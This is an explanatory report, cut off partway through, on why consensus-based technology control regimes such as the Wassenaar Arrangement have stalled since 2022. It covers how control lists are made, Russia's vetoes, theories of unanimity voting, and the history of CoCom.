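# Why consensus-based technology control regimes stall, and what replaces them

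## How technology control regimes work

A technology control regime is an informal group of states that agree on a common list of sensitive goods, software and technical information, and commit to requiring a government licence to export anything on it. There are four main regimes. Three deal with weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. The broadest, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and many advanced civilian technologies that armed forces also want, including electronics, computers, lasers, encryption, navigation equipment and jet engines. All four decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. Since 2022, Russia has used this rule to hold up contested additions to the Wassenaar list, and states that want to control new technologies have looked for other ways to do so.

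### The basic vocabulary

A *dual-use item* is a good, a piece of software or a technology with both civilian and military uses. Factories cut and weld metal with fibre lasers, for example, and a small battery-powered one could dazzle a soldier looking through a gunsight. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, finds the idea in the work of Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who sorted cargoes into goods useful only in war, goods of no use in war, and goods useful in both. In export control, "technology" means only the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether it comes as drawings or as training.

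A *control list* identifies the items that nobody may export without a *licence*, which is the government's permission for an export. Its entries define items by measurable properties, such as a laser's output power. An official checks whether the product matches an entry, then considers who will receive it and for what purpose. Governments normally grant licences, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the four regimes, describes cooperation as the principle and restriction as the exception. Under the "catch-all" rule, an exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a weapon of mass destruction.

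*Re-export* is the shipment of an item from the country that first received it to another country. Supplier governments try to keep some control over re-exports. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, for instance, a government that imports nuclear equipment has to promise not to pass it to a third government without the original supplier's consent. A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export even though nothing crosses a border. A laser company that lets a visiting foreign engineer study controlled production drawings may need a licence, just as if it had mailed the drawings abroad.

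Two more terms come from debates about controlling AI. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the files that store them has the model. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers and governments run evaluations to learn, for example, whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

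### The four regimes

| Regime | Subject | Began | Size | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use items that help make them | 1975 | 48 governments | Yes | Yes, since 2004 | No |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological agents, and equipment for making them | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | No | No | Yes, since 2018 |
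| Missile Technology Control Regime | Rockets and drones that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and their parts | 1987 | 35 countries | Yes, since 1995 | No | Yes, since 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and general dual-use technology | 1996 | 42 countries | Yes, as a founder | No | Yes, since 2017 |

Governments created each of the three older regimes in response to a particular concern. Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India, which was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The test showed that a buyer could use technology sold for peaceful purposes to build such a device. The Australia Group followed the discovery that Iraq had bought much of the material for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade. The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to limit the spread of the most destabilising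 means of delivering nuclear weapons, and its members later extended it to cover the delivery of chemical and biological weapons.

Admitting a new member also requires consensus, which explains some of the gaps in the table. India has applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group but remains outside it. The stated obstacle is that India has not joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Washington. *Multilateral export controls*, an overview by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, attributes the failure of India's 2016 bid to China. China has tried to join the other three regimes and failed each time.

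According to Real Instituto Elcano, a group that includes every important supplier covers more of the market but has more to disagree about. The Australia Group never admitted Russia or China, so it agrees more easily, but its rules don't cover two large chemical producers. At their annual meeting in Paris, its members updated their control lists and, in the same public statement, expressed concern about Russian chemical weapons activity (Australia Group, 2026). Russia would probably not have agreed to that text if it were a member.

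Wassenaar's job is also harder because more money is at stake. Few firms earn much from exporting items that are useful mainly for nuclear or chemical weapons, and Evans calls the economic effect of most controls on them marginal. The Wassenaar dual-use list, however, covers ordinary commercial goods, and a slight change in its wording can put a licence requirement on a significant share of a country's exports. Each delegation therefore has to consider its country's industry as well as its military.

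### From a proposal to a law

In 2007 a Wassenaar member proposed new control text for fibre lasers. It argued that the lasers had become light, compact and efficient enough to run on batteries, and so could be used in portable weapons that dazzle people hundreds of metres away or more. Evans describes in detail the process for such a proposal, which takes at least a year and often much longer.

The proposing government starts by filling in a form with thirteen sections, including the current text, the proposed text and a technical justification. It also has to address agreed criteria: whether the item is a key element in building up military capability, whether buyers can get it from a country outside the Arrangement, whether governments can control it in practice, and whether another regime already covers it. The second criterion matters a great deal for the laser, because if a non-member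 sells the same product, members lose sales and the control protects nobody.

Only a state can formally propose a change to a regime's control list. The idea often comes from a defence ministry that has spotted a gap in the list, or from a licensing officer whose applicants keep misreading an entry. A company that is barred from selling something its foreign competitors sell freely has to persuade its own government to propose the change.

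The government uploads its proposal to a secure system in early March, and the other governments work out their positions. The Experts Group, a body of national specialists that does most of the negotiating, then considers it with the rest of the year's proposals, which Evans says usually number about 60 in all. When Evans wrote, the United States, Britain and Russia each sent ten or more delegates, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent anyone. Company engineers may attend only as part of a national delegation. At the end of the first session, which lasts two weeks, the group polls every state on every proposal.

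Over the summer, smaller technical groups negotiate wording and numbers, such as the threshold above which a seller needs a licence for a laser. Evans doubts that anyone can separate this work from politics, as officials like to do, since delegates know whose products fall on which side of a line. If the autumn session reaches agreement, the text goes to the Plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, which normally takes place in December. Few of the officials there took part in the expert talks. A state that cannot accept the change has to say so in front of all the members, so the experts try to resolve political problems beforehand, but they do not always succeed. Even before 2014, several states had vetoed every change in a given year to make a point about something else.

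A failed proposal can come back the next year. By an unwritten rule, it may stay under consideration for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw it and write a new one.

If the member states agree to the laser text, nothing changes for exporters until their governments write it into national law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, the public page where the agreed texts appear, therefore carries a notice that the date of effect may vary from state to state. Some countries apply the Wassenaar list as it stands, so they need no extra time, while others need most of a year.

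The European Union is slow to adopt regime decisions. The European Commission drafts a regulation amending the EU's own dual-use list, and the European Parliament and the member governments then have two months to object before it can take effect. The Commission announced the amendment carrying the regimes' 2025 decisions on 14 September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published it on 19 November, according to *Check your material master*, a notice by the trade software company AEB, so the Wassenaar decisions of December 2025 took more than eleven months to reach European exporters. The amendment is binding on exporters throughout the EU, including those in Cyprus, which does not belong to Wassenaar. Britain keeps its own control list in domestic law, in the Export Control Order 2008.

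Delay of this sort matters most for products that change quickly. In the 1990s Wassenaar controlled computers by their theoretical operating speed. A new limit took around two years to go from proposal to national law, and in that time the speed of a typical machine was likely to double. Delegates therefore had to guess how fast machines would be when the limit took effect. Officials had invented the measure they used, "composite theoretical performance", for the control list. Manufacturers used it for nothing else, and had to run special tests to learn whether their machines needed a licence.

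### What members owe each other

No step in this process creates an international legal duty. The WTO describes Wassenaar decisions as "politically binding", meaning that a government that ignores one loses standing with the others but breaks no law. Under the founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the decision to allow or refuse any export is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". The missile regime has no system for verifying that members comply. If two members read the same laser entry differently, they can only discuss it.

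When a Wassenaar member refuses certain exports to countries outside the group, it notifies the other members, but they are not obliged to refuse as well. If another member approves essentially the same sale within three years, and the item is on the list's more sensitive tiers, it must notify all members after the approval, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. Members of the missile regime go slightly further by agreeing to consult the government that refused before they consider making the sale themselves.

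Members do not even share the same duty to control the items on the list. A footnote in the founding text records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help in selecting items. The footnote also named France until 2009.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was much stricter. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. Its members agreed that the controls were aimed at the Soviet Union and other communist states, including China, and they kept their lists secret. Most importantly, CoCom reviewed individual sales. A French firm that wanted to export a controlled computer to China needed a licence from the French government and then CoCom's approval.

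The end of the Cold War removed the reason for CoCom. In November 1993 its members agreed to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, although they went on applying its lists at home while they negotiated a successor. Russia joined those negotiations in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. That December the participants agreed to establish the successor in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. Its first plenary, in April 1996, broke off because the members could not reach consensus. They reached it in July, with 33 founding members.

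Russia went from being a target of the earlier regime to being a founder of the Wassenaar Arrangement within a few years, so the new body could hardly be aimed at a particular country as its predecessor was. Its founding text commits members to preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, and adds that the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members no longer review each other's licences. The control lists are public, and in *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the Wassenaar secretariat, offered them to every interested country as a basis for its own controls.

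The loss of a shared enemy was a more fundamental change than these procedural ones. CoCom members often disagreed about what to control, but they agreed on which destinations were a concern. Each Wassenaar member decides that for itself, and since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, many have worried about Russia, which is a member and can block decisions by refusing its consent.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text provides that members take all decisions by consensus, so one member can stop a revision to the control lists. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a commonly used profile by an American security non-profit, can mislead on this point because it includes the absence of a veto over list revisions among the differences from CoCom. Compared with CoCom, members gained discretion over how they apply a revision once they have agreed to it.

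### Regimes, treaties, sanctions and embargoes

A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that join it. One example is the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for authorising exports of conventional weapons and has 118 member countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). Some regimes rely on treaties without being treaties themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group details what the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires of exporters, and every Australia Group country is a party to the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons. Wassenaar's dual-use list has no such treaty behind it to set a minimum if the members disagree.

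A sanctions coalition is a group of states that restrict dealings with a named country because of something it has done. The restrictions may cover banks, oil or shipping as well as technology. An arms embargo bans only the supply of weapons to a named destination, and the UN Security Council can make one compulsory for every state. A control list names items rather than countries, and with rare exceptions it requires a licence for their export instead of banning it. The clearest exception is in the missile regime, whose guidelines rule out any export of factories for its most sensitive class of rockets and drones.

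The same government can use several of these instruments at once. In May 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU removed Russia from the destinations covered by its general export authorisations, which are standing permissions that let exporters ship without applying individually. The European Commission lists this step alongside its routine updates of the dual-use list in *The delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026). The EU acted under its own law and needed no regime's approval, and Russia remained a member of Wassenaar.

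## What has stalled since 2022 and what has not

A regime has *stalled* when its members can no longer add contested new items to the common list but still agree on routine updates. The wording of a new control is ready and many members want it, but at least one refuses. If the experts are still settling the wording, the regime is only slow. A regime has collapsed when members stop meeting, resign, or drop the list from their national law. A regime can also become irrelevant without any deadlock, if governments no longer look at its list when they decide what to control.

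At first it was hard to tell whether Wassenaar was stalled or just slow. Members submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review of its lists, compared with about 60 in what Evans thought was a usual year. That autumn they were still discussing controls on quantum technologies, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), communications interception and drone jamming. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a survey of the year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann expected these controls to need more time whatever happened in Ukraine.

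In October 2023, officials, academics and company experts met in Belgium to discuss the regimes' future. The Chaudfontaine Group's synopsis of the talks, *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024), calls the stalemate "partial" because activities such as reviewing guidance continued as normal. The group attributed the stalemate partly to Russian obstruction and partly to the technical difficulty of defining controls on surveillance tools and quantum computing.

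The technical explanation is now much less convincing. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a think-tank commentary, reports that by late 2024 eleven countries had introduced or announced controls similar to American ones on technologies such as quantum computers and semiconductors. In June 2025 the EU's member states agreed that they could and should apply such controls across the whole EU, and 26 of Wassenaar's 42 members are EU countries. Governments could hardly have written these controls into law if nobody knew how to define them. The delay is also longer than normal. Adding a new technology takes up to three years, according to CSIS, but the quantum proposals, already under discussion in 2022, were still not on the list after the December 2025 plenary.

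### The blocked items

SIPRI, in a June 2026 briefing, counts several major proposals that Wassenaar has failed to adopt since 2022, and mentions discussions there of quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing. A longer list comes from the European Parliament's research service, whose briefing the trade press summarised in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). It covers the additions that the European Commission made to the EU's own list in September 2025:

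- quantum computers and related technology
- equipment for making and testing semiconductors
- advanced computing chips and the assemblies that contain them
- coatings for high temperatures
- additive manufacturing machines and materials
- peptide synthesisers, which build short chains of amino acids

Russia probably did not block every item here. Peptide synthesisers belong to the Australia Group's field of chemical and biological weapons, and Russia has no vote in that group.

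A Latvian government portal hosts an annex called *Technical Proposals*, a supplement to the EU list that sets out 19 new controls in Wassenaar's own numbering, with exact thresholds. The annex does not name the sponsors of the proposals or say what happened to them at Wassenaar, but its subjects closely match those of the blocked proposals.

The threshold for a quantum computer depends on its error rate and its number of qubits, the machine's basic units. The text would control a machine with 34 to 99 working qubits only if its average error rate on a basic two-qubit operation is at most 1 in 10,000. For 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The limit loosens in further steps, and a machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs a licence whatever its error rate. The control leaves out quantum annealers, a more specialised type of machine.

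The entry on lithography covers the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It would control every machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. A machine with a longer wavelength needs a licence only if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and can align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres. The annex calculates the smallest feature as follows:

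smallest feature = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. A machine with a 193-nanometre source and an aperture of 1.35, typical of the best of its type, comes out at about 36 nanometres, so it meets the first condition.

Advanced chips would need a licence if their "total processing performance" reached 6,000. This is the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, doubled and then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 375 trillion such operations on 8-bit numbers scores exactly 6,000 (2 × 375 × 8). The annex's second example, 150 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers, is wrong because it yields only 4,800. The United States set 4,800 as the threshold for its own chip exports in October 2023, so the drafters probably adapted American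 text and did not update this example.

The remaining entries include know-how for making gate-all-around transistors (a recent design in which the gate surrounds the current-carrying channel), machines that deposit or etch very thin layers, refrigerators for quantum research, and metal 3D printers that measure the melting metal and adjust as they build. Much of this is commercial equipment, and makers of advanced civilian chips are among its main buyers.

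### Who proposed them and who objected

Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, and the states that sponsored these proposals have not been named publicly, either by SIPRI or in the EU's reports. The American wording in the chip entry suggests that the United States contributed to that text, but another government could have borrowed the wording.

The evidence about who objected is much better. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, its review of 2025, attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto, and the June 2026 briefing reports that Russia has also vetoed new items in the missile and nuclear regimes. The European Parliament's researchers also blame Russia. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) is more guarded. Its *Implementation Progress Report 2025* refers to "geopolitical tensions" and to technologies blocked in the regimes, but that passage does not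 name the country responsible.

These accounts agree, and they fit Russia's evident interest in resisting controls that its adversaries want. But they are not fully independent, because they all come from Western institutions, which presumably rely in part on officials from the states that wanted the controls. None of them lists the proposals Russia rejected, with the year and stated reason for each.

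So we can safely conclude that Russia has been blocking contested additions, but it is less certain that Russia was the only obstacle to each one. India, Türkiye, Mexico and South Africa are also members, and a government with its own doubts about a control on chipmaking equipment could keep quiet while Russia objected. The EU's agreement in June 2025 is strong evidence that 26 members were not obstacles, but much weaker evidence about the others.

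### What Wassenaar still agreed

The chair of each Wassenaar plenary publishes a short statement of results. The table draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the matching statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Plenary in Vienna | New controls announced | Examples of other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November–1 December 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updated entries on high-performance computers, lasers and equipment for jamming satellite navigation |
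| 30 November 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Updated entries on high-performance electronics; clearer ones on sonar and encryption |
| 4–5 December 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft and their components; technology for making metal powders for high-performance 3D printing | Clearer entries on directed-energy weapons and on coated wafers for chipmaking |
| 3–4 December 2025 | None | Updated entries on lasers and imaging sensors; removal of certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems |

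The statements are weak evidence that the members get along. Brockmann explains that Wassenaar's appeared in 2022, when the missile and nuclear regimes could not agree on a public text, because it is a chair's statement and does not need consensus. Much of the wording also repeats from year to year. The list changes are better evidence, because Russia had to accept each of them.

Some proposals have passed while others in the same broad field of technology have failed. In 2024 the members agreed to control the know-how for making metal powders for advanced 3D printing, but the proposal on the printers themselves remained blocked. In 2023 they added some equipment for producing electronic components, but the main proposals on chipmaking machines were not adopted. Russia has therefore accepted some controls on semiconductors and 3D printing, and there is no public explanation of how it chooses.

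The chair's statements for 2022, 2023 and 2024 each announced new controls, but the 2025 statement announced only updates, clarifications and removals. According to EEAS, the members raised the energy density above which rechargeable batteries need a licence, revised the power thresholds for lasers, clarified an entry on seabed survey equipment, and made many editorial corrections. These changes are useful, but they mostly maintain existing entries. One year is too little to show a trend, and the short statement may have omitted a minor new control.

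The next plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due in Vienna in December 2026 and was to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No report of its outcome had appeared by 5 December.

Governments have continued to use Wassenaar to work out what to control, even when it could not adopt the resulting proposals. SIPRI credits it with giving governments a forum to discuss controls that they later adopted nationally or through the EU. The Brussels Times reported that when the Commission updated the EU list again in September 2026, it included further commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar, as well as the regimes' formal decisions of 2025.

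### The other three regimes

The Missile Technology Control Regime has had the most trouble. Russia held the rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and most partners stopped working with the chair. Russia still made official outreach visits, beginning with Belarus about a week after the invasion. All the partners attended the October 2022 plenary in Switzerland, where they agreed on a few editorial changes and clarifications to the control list but not on a public statement. The regime held no plenary in 2025 because members could not agree on a chair. EEAS does not identify who was responsible.

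Some of the missile regime's difficulties began before the war. It last admitted a member in 2016. Nine EU countries, including Estonia and Cyprus, are waiting to join, and the EEAS calls the obstruction of their applications longstanding.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is in better condition, although it has had similar political disputes. Its members failed to agree on a public statement in 2022 and again at their Cape Town plenary in July 2025. In Cape Town they also deadlocked over who would chair the 2026 plenary, though they confirmed Argentina as chair of the group until the end of that year. The technical work has continued. In 2022 the members agreed on two small changes concerning machines that can make parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges, and the EU's September 2026 update included decisions the group made in 2025.

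The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, shows no sign of stalling. In 2022 its members added four marine toxins to its lists and removed cholera toxin. In Sydney in July 2025, they updated the lists and added new items in response to emerging threats, according to the Australia Group (2025).

This contrast may partly reflect other differences, since the Australia Group covers goods that matter less commercially than Wassenaar's and is supported by treaties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a fairer comparison with the Australia Group because it shares both features but includes Russia. Its members can still make technical changes, but they struggle to agree on a chair or a public text, which the Australia Group does without apparent difficulty. This suggests that Russia's presence matters most for political decisions and contested additions. The comparison is still imperfect because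 China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not the Australia Group.

The pattern is similar for enlargement. Albania and Montenegro both want to join Wassenaar. The European Commission reported that one participating country, which it did not name, had blocked Albania's accession, and The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* blames Russia for blocking Montenegro's. Both countries became formal adherents of the Australia Group in 2025, publicly committing to its guidelines and lists. But a country declares adherence on its own, and the group has not admitted a full member since 2018.

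### Why Russia remains and the others have not left

In January 2024 American and European officials discussed an arrangement that became known as "Wassenaar minus one", under which the other members would either remove Russia or carry on without it. Removing Russia is practically impossible because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS concludes that a decision to do so would need the agreement of all 42, including Russia. Switching to majority voting would also require unanimous agreement. CSIS mentions one of the few precedents in other organizations, the South American trade bloc Mercosur's indefinite suspension of Venezuela in 2016.

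Russia has good reasons to stay. Membership gives it international status and lets it keep the Arrangement from turning against it and block proposals that would harm its economic or security interests. If it resigned, the other members could adopt the controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

The other 41 could instead resign together and found a new body, but they would have to agree on its purpose. CSIS reports that European governments fear a new regime would explicitly target China and so threaten their trade with China. An attempt to exclude Russia could also alienate other members and lead to a "minus several" arrangement. Losing India or Türkiye would leave more suppliers outside the common list. The Chaudfontaine experts considered a duplicate regime open only to states that met certain conditions. Some thought it the most desirable way to prevent proliferation, while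 others thought it among the least desirable, partly because it might leave out major suppliers.

Leaving would also mean giving up a part of the Wassenaar Arrangement that still works, its dual-use list. Many countries base their laws on the list, and CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the non-members with similar controls. If the members dissolved the Arrangement, governments would need another common source for thousands of technical definitions, and exporters would face more differences between countries' rules.

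Leaving has little benefit, because a member that wants to control quantum computers can already do so under its own law. This is probably the main reason the other members put up with Russia's veto.

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2023), which reviewed 2022, left open how much of the export control system could survive the crisis. Three years later, SIPRI found that states were increasingly acting alone or through other groups, but that nobody had made a significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments.

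A member can also reduce its participation without resigning. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced working-level contact with foreign governments. SIPRI now says the United States was a leading member of all four regimes "until recently". Reduced US participation is a different problem from a Russian veto, and it could also weaken the regimes' routine work, which depends on national experts attending meetings and negotiating the text.

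## Why a unanimity rule lets one member block the rest

Wassenaar's members have decided by consensus since 1996 and kept adding new controls under that rule for more than 25 years, so the rule alone can't explain why contested additions have failed since 2022. The likely reason is that Russia's interests now differ more from those of most other members. Political scientists have studied how decision rules and conflicting interests combine, mostly in parliaments and environmental treaties, and their work helps show when one member can block the rest.

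### The argument, premise by premise

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme" in a book about managing fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), trace it to three assumptions, and Underdal's own wording adds a fourth:

1. A decision needs the consent of every state to which it will apply.
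2. Each state works out what a proposal would mean for it and responds accordingly.
3. Each state cares only about its own gains and losses, not about anyone else's.
4. States judge the proposal on its own merits, so nobody trades consent for a favour elsewhere.

Under a unanimity rule, a group can usually adopt only what its least enthusiastic member will accept. Suppose one government wants to license exports of quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, another would start at 100, and a third at 2,000. All three can agree to start at 2,000. If the third government opposes any control, the group can't adopt one.

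Underdal's law assumes that states are indifferent to what others gain, which is doubtful for Russia since 2022. A state in conflict with most of the group may count their gain as its loss, and so reject a control that would otherwise do it no harm. The prospects for agreement are then worse than the law implies.

States also trade their consent. Underdal accepted that arguments, compensation or pressure can move a reluctant state, but such a state may then hold out for concessions. *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays*, a release from the Finnish business school Hanken, describes a model in which tough public posturing and delay are common under unanimity. Its example is Turkey, which used its vote on Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO to make them lift arms embargoes and adopt counter-terrorism policies it wanted. The Wassenaar members that once vetoed a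 whole year's changes over an unrelated matter used the rule similarly. In principle, the other members could offer Russia something in return for its consent to the blocked items. But Russia's demands would presumably involve sanctions or the war, and few governments would meet them in exchange for an entry on 3D printers.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a "veto player" as any person or body whose agreement is required for a change. He argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. The distance between positions matters most for Wassenaar. A new member whose views lie between those of existing members may not make change any harder, because a change that satisfies the extremes will usually satisfy the newcomer too. By this reasoning, Albania could join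 without making decisions much harder, but China probably could not. A diplomatic source quoted by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, in *Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?* (2026) thought existing members, including Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan, might disagree about a Chinese application.

Hovi and Sprinz add that the outcome depends on whether, without agreement, the existing joint arrangement continues or each state decides for itself. Both happen in Wassenaar. An entry already on the list stays there until all 42 members agree to change it, while each government makes its own decision about unlisted items. The consensus rule therefore protects old controls as firmly as it blocks new ones. Hovi and Sprinz illustrate this with the UN sanctions on Iraq, which any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed in 1990 but no member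 could lift alone once they were in place. In the same way, Russia can't delete the controls it accepted before 2022. The list doesn't shrink, but parts of it are frozen, so it covers a little less of the important technology every year.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, helps explain why some changes still pass. He distinguishes two problems that lead states to make rules together. In one, states want to avoid the same bad outcome, such as radio stations interfering with each other, though they may disagree about which rule should prevent it. Such a rule enforces itself, because a state that breaks it suffers immediately. In the other, all states would gain from restraint but each is tempted to cheat, so the rule needs monitoring and enforcement.

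Export control involves both problems. Clearer wording for an entry on lasers or batteries helps every government that uses the list, including Russia. A new restriction requires suppliers to give up sales, which makes sense only if they broadly agree about which buyers are dangerous. This fits the record, in which updates have passed and major additions have failed, although Russia accepted some new controls until 2024. CSIS quotes Stein's view that regimes last as long as the interests that produced them. On this account, the members' interests changed first, and the consensus rule then turned that change into a deadlock.

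### The arithmetic of 42 members

Suppose each member independently accepts a proposal with the same probability *p*. Silence counts as acceptance, since consensus requires only that nobody objects. The chance that the proposal passes is *p* raised to the number of members, or *p*⁴² for Wassenaar. The table also gives the result for a group of 17, the size CoCom eventually reached.

| Chance that each member accepts | Chance of passing with 42 members | Chance of passing with 17 members |
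|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 66% | 84% |
| 0.98 | 43% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 42% |

Under a unanimity rule, even a group of very agreeable members would reject many proposals. If each of 35 members independently objected to one proposal in fifty, more than half of all proposals would fail.

This calculation is a useful warning about size, but its main assumption, that members decide independently, is wrong. EU governments consult each other, and if all 26 EU members of Wassenaar took a common position, only 17 separate decisions would remain, which would raise the chance of agreement. Opposed interests lower that chance, and their effect is much stronger. If 41 members are certain to accept a proposal and one is certain to refuse, the average chance of acceptance is 41 in 42, or about 98%. If all 42 members decided independently with that probability, the proposal would pass 36% of the time, but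 with one member certain to refuse, it never passes.

The two models also predict different results for second attempts. A proposal may normally stay under consideration for three years. With a 43% chance of passing each year, it would have an 81% chance of passing at least once in that time. Repeated failure of the same proposals therefore looks much more like a fixed objection than bad luck.

The remedy depends on why proposals are blocked. If members have independent doubts, cutting the group from 42 to 17 would help a great deal, whichever members left. If one member always objects, the same cut would achieve nothing unless that member left.

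### Other explanations for the stall

The pace of technology, a rival explanation for the stall, can't account for the common list's continued lack of controls on quantum computers, because governments facing the same pace wrote national ones. Rapid change does make a yearly procedure look slow, and it makes leaving entries unchanged more harmful.

Commercial interests are a better explanation, because a new control costs somebody sales. Yet some affected industries want the common list to work. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, called on Wassenaar members to implement the proposals they had discussed whether or not Russia vetoed them. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the difficulty of adding items had led to more unilateral, unharmonised decisions. Firms that expect controls anyway have good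 reason to want their competitors to face the same ones. Commercial interests probably affect which proposals governments make and where they set the thresholds. They may also give some members a private reason to welcome Russia's veto, though there is no public evidence of this.

Disagreement about China is the most serious rival to the unanimity rule as an explanation for why these regimes stall. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare CoCom with current American policy in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They observe that most Wassenaar members implicitly wanted to focus on disruptive states such as North Korea and Iran, and that members have never agreed to treat China as a target. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are already on the Wassenaar list, but members remain free to sell them to China.

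Because members disagree about China, the list would be a weak instrument against China even if Russia left. But that disagreement doesn't explain why the additions failed, since European governments that are wary of confronting China still put these items on their own lists. The additions failed because Russia objected.

### CoCom worked under the same rule

CoCom's history suggests that a unanimity rule alone does not stall a control regime. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) explains that CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous because none of them was legally binding. Yet by one estimate, based on published national lists and private interviews, its embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 in July 1958.

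The economist Bown (2023) points out that CoCom's unanimity rule was not a problem at first, because the allies were still recovering from the war and depended on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. An American law, the Battle Act, provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states, although Washington never did so. By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid, and over the following decades CoCom's controls became looser.

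Leverage can't be the whole explanation, however. By 1979 it had largely disappeared, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but European and Japanese officials still considered CoCom useful. West German officials complained about American delays, and French officials complained about almost every aspect of it, including their allies' commercial motives. But none of the officials interviewed in either country questioned the need to keep weapons from communist states. They were allies with a common adversary, and they disagreed about dual-use goods, which had to be settled item by item. According to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, written around the time of the 1982–83 list review and released in 2008, unanimity reinforced consensus and made the controls more effective where members agreed, but gave every country a veto where their security and trade interests diverged.

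CoCom also reviewed individual sales, and its unanimity rule let the strictest member keep a restriction in place by vetoing an exception. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests for exceptions to the embargo and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Wassenaar members decide on sales for themselves, but adding an item to the control lists requires consensus, so the member least willing to add it can block the new entry.

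Governments tolerated CoCom's unanimity rule partly because they did not always obey it. A government could invoke its national interest and sell despite a refusal, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, it didn't submit an awkward case. Lind and Mastanduno describe a serious case of evasion in which Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machinery that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

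### India's two requests to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a harder test, because its members disagreed about India. In September 2008 the group, which then had 45 members, exempted India from its rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. The United States wanted the exemption to carry out a civil nuclear agreement with India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several others objected strongly, and a first meeting in August ended without a decision. The objectors gave way in September, after intense American lobbying and after India publicly repeated its commitment to a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing.

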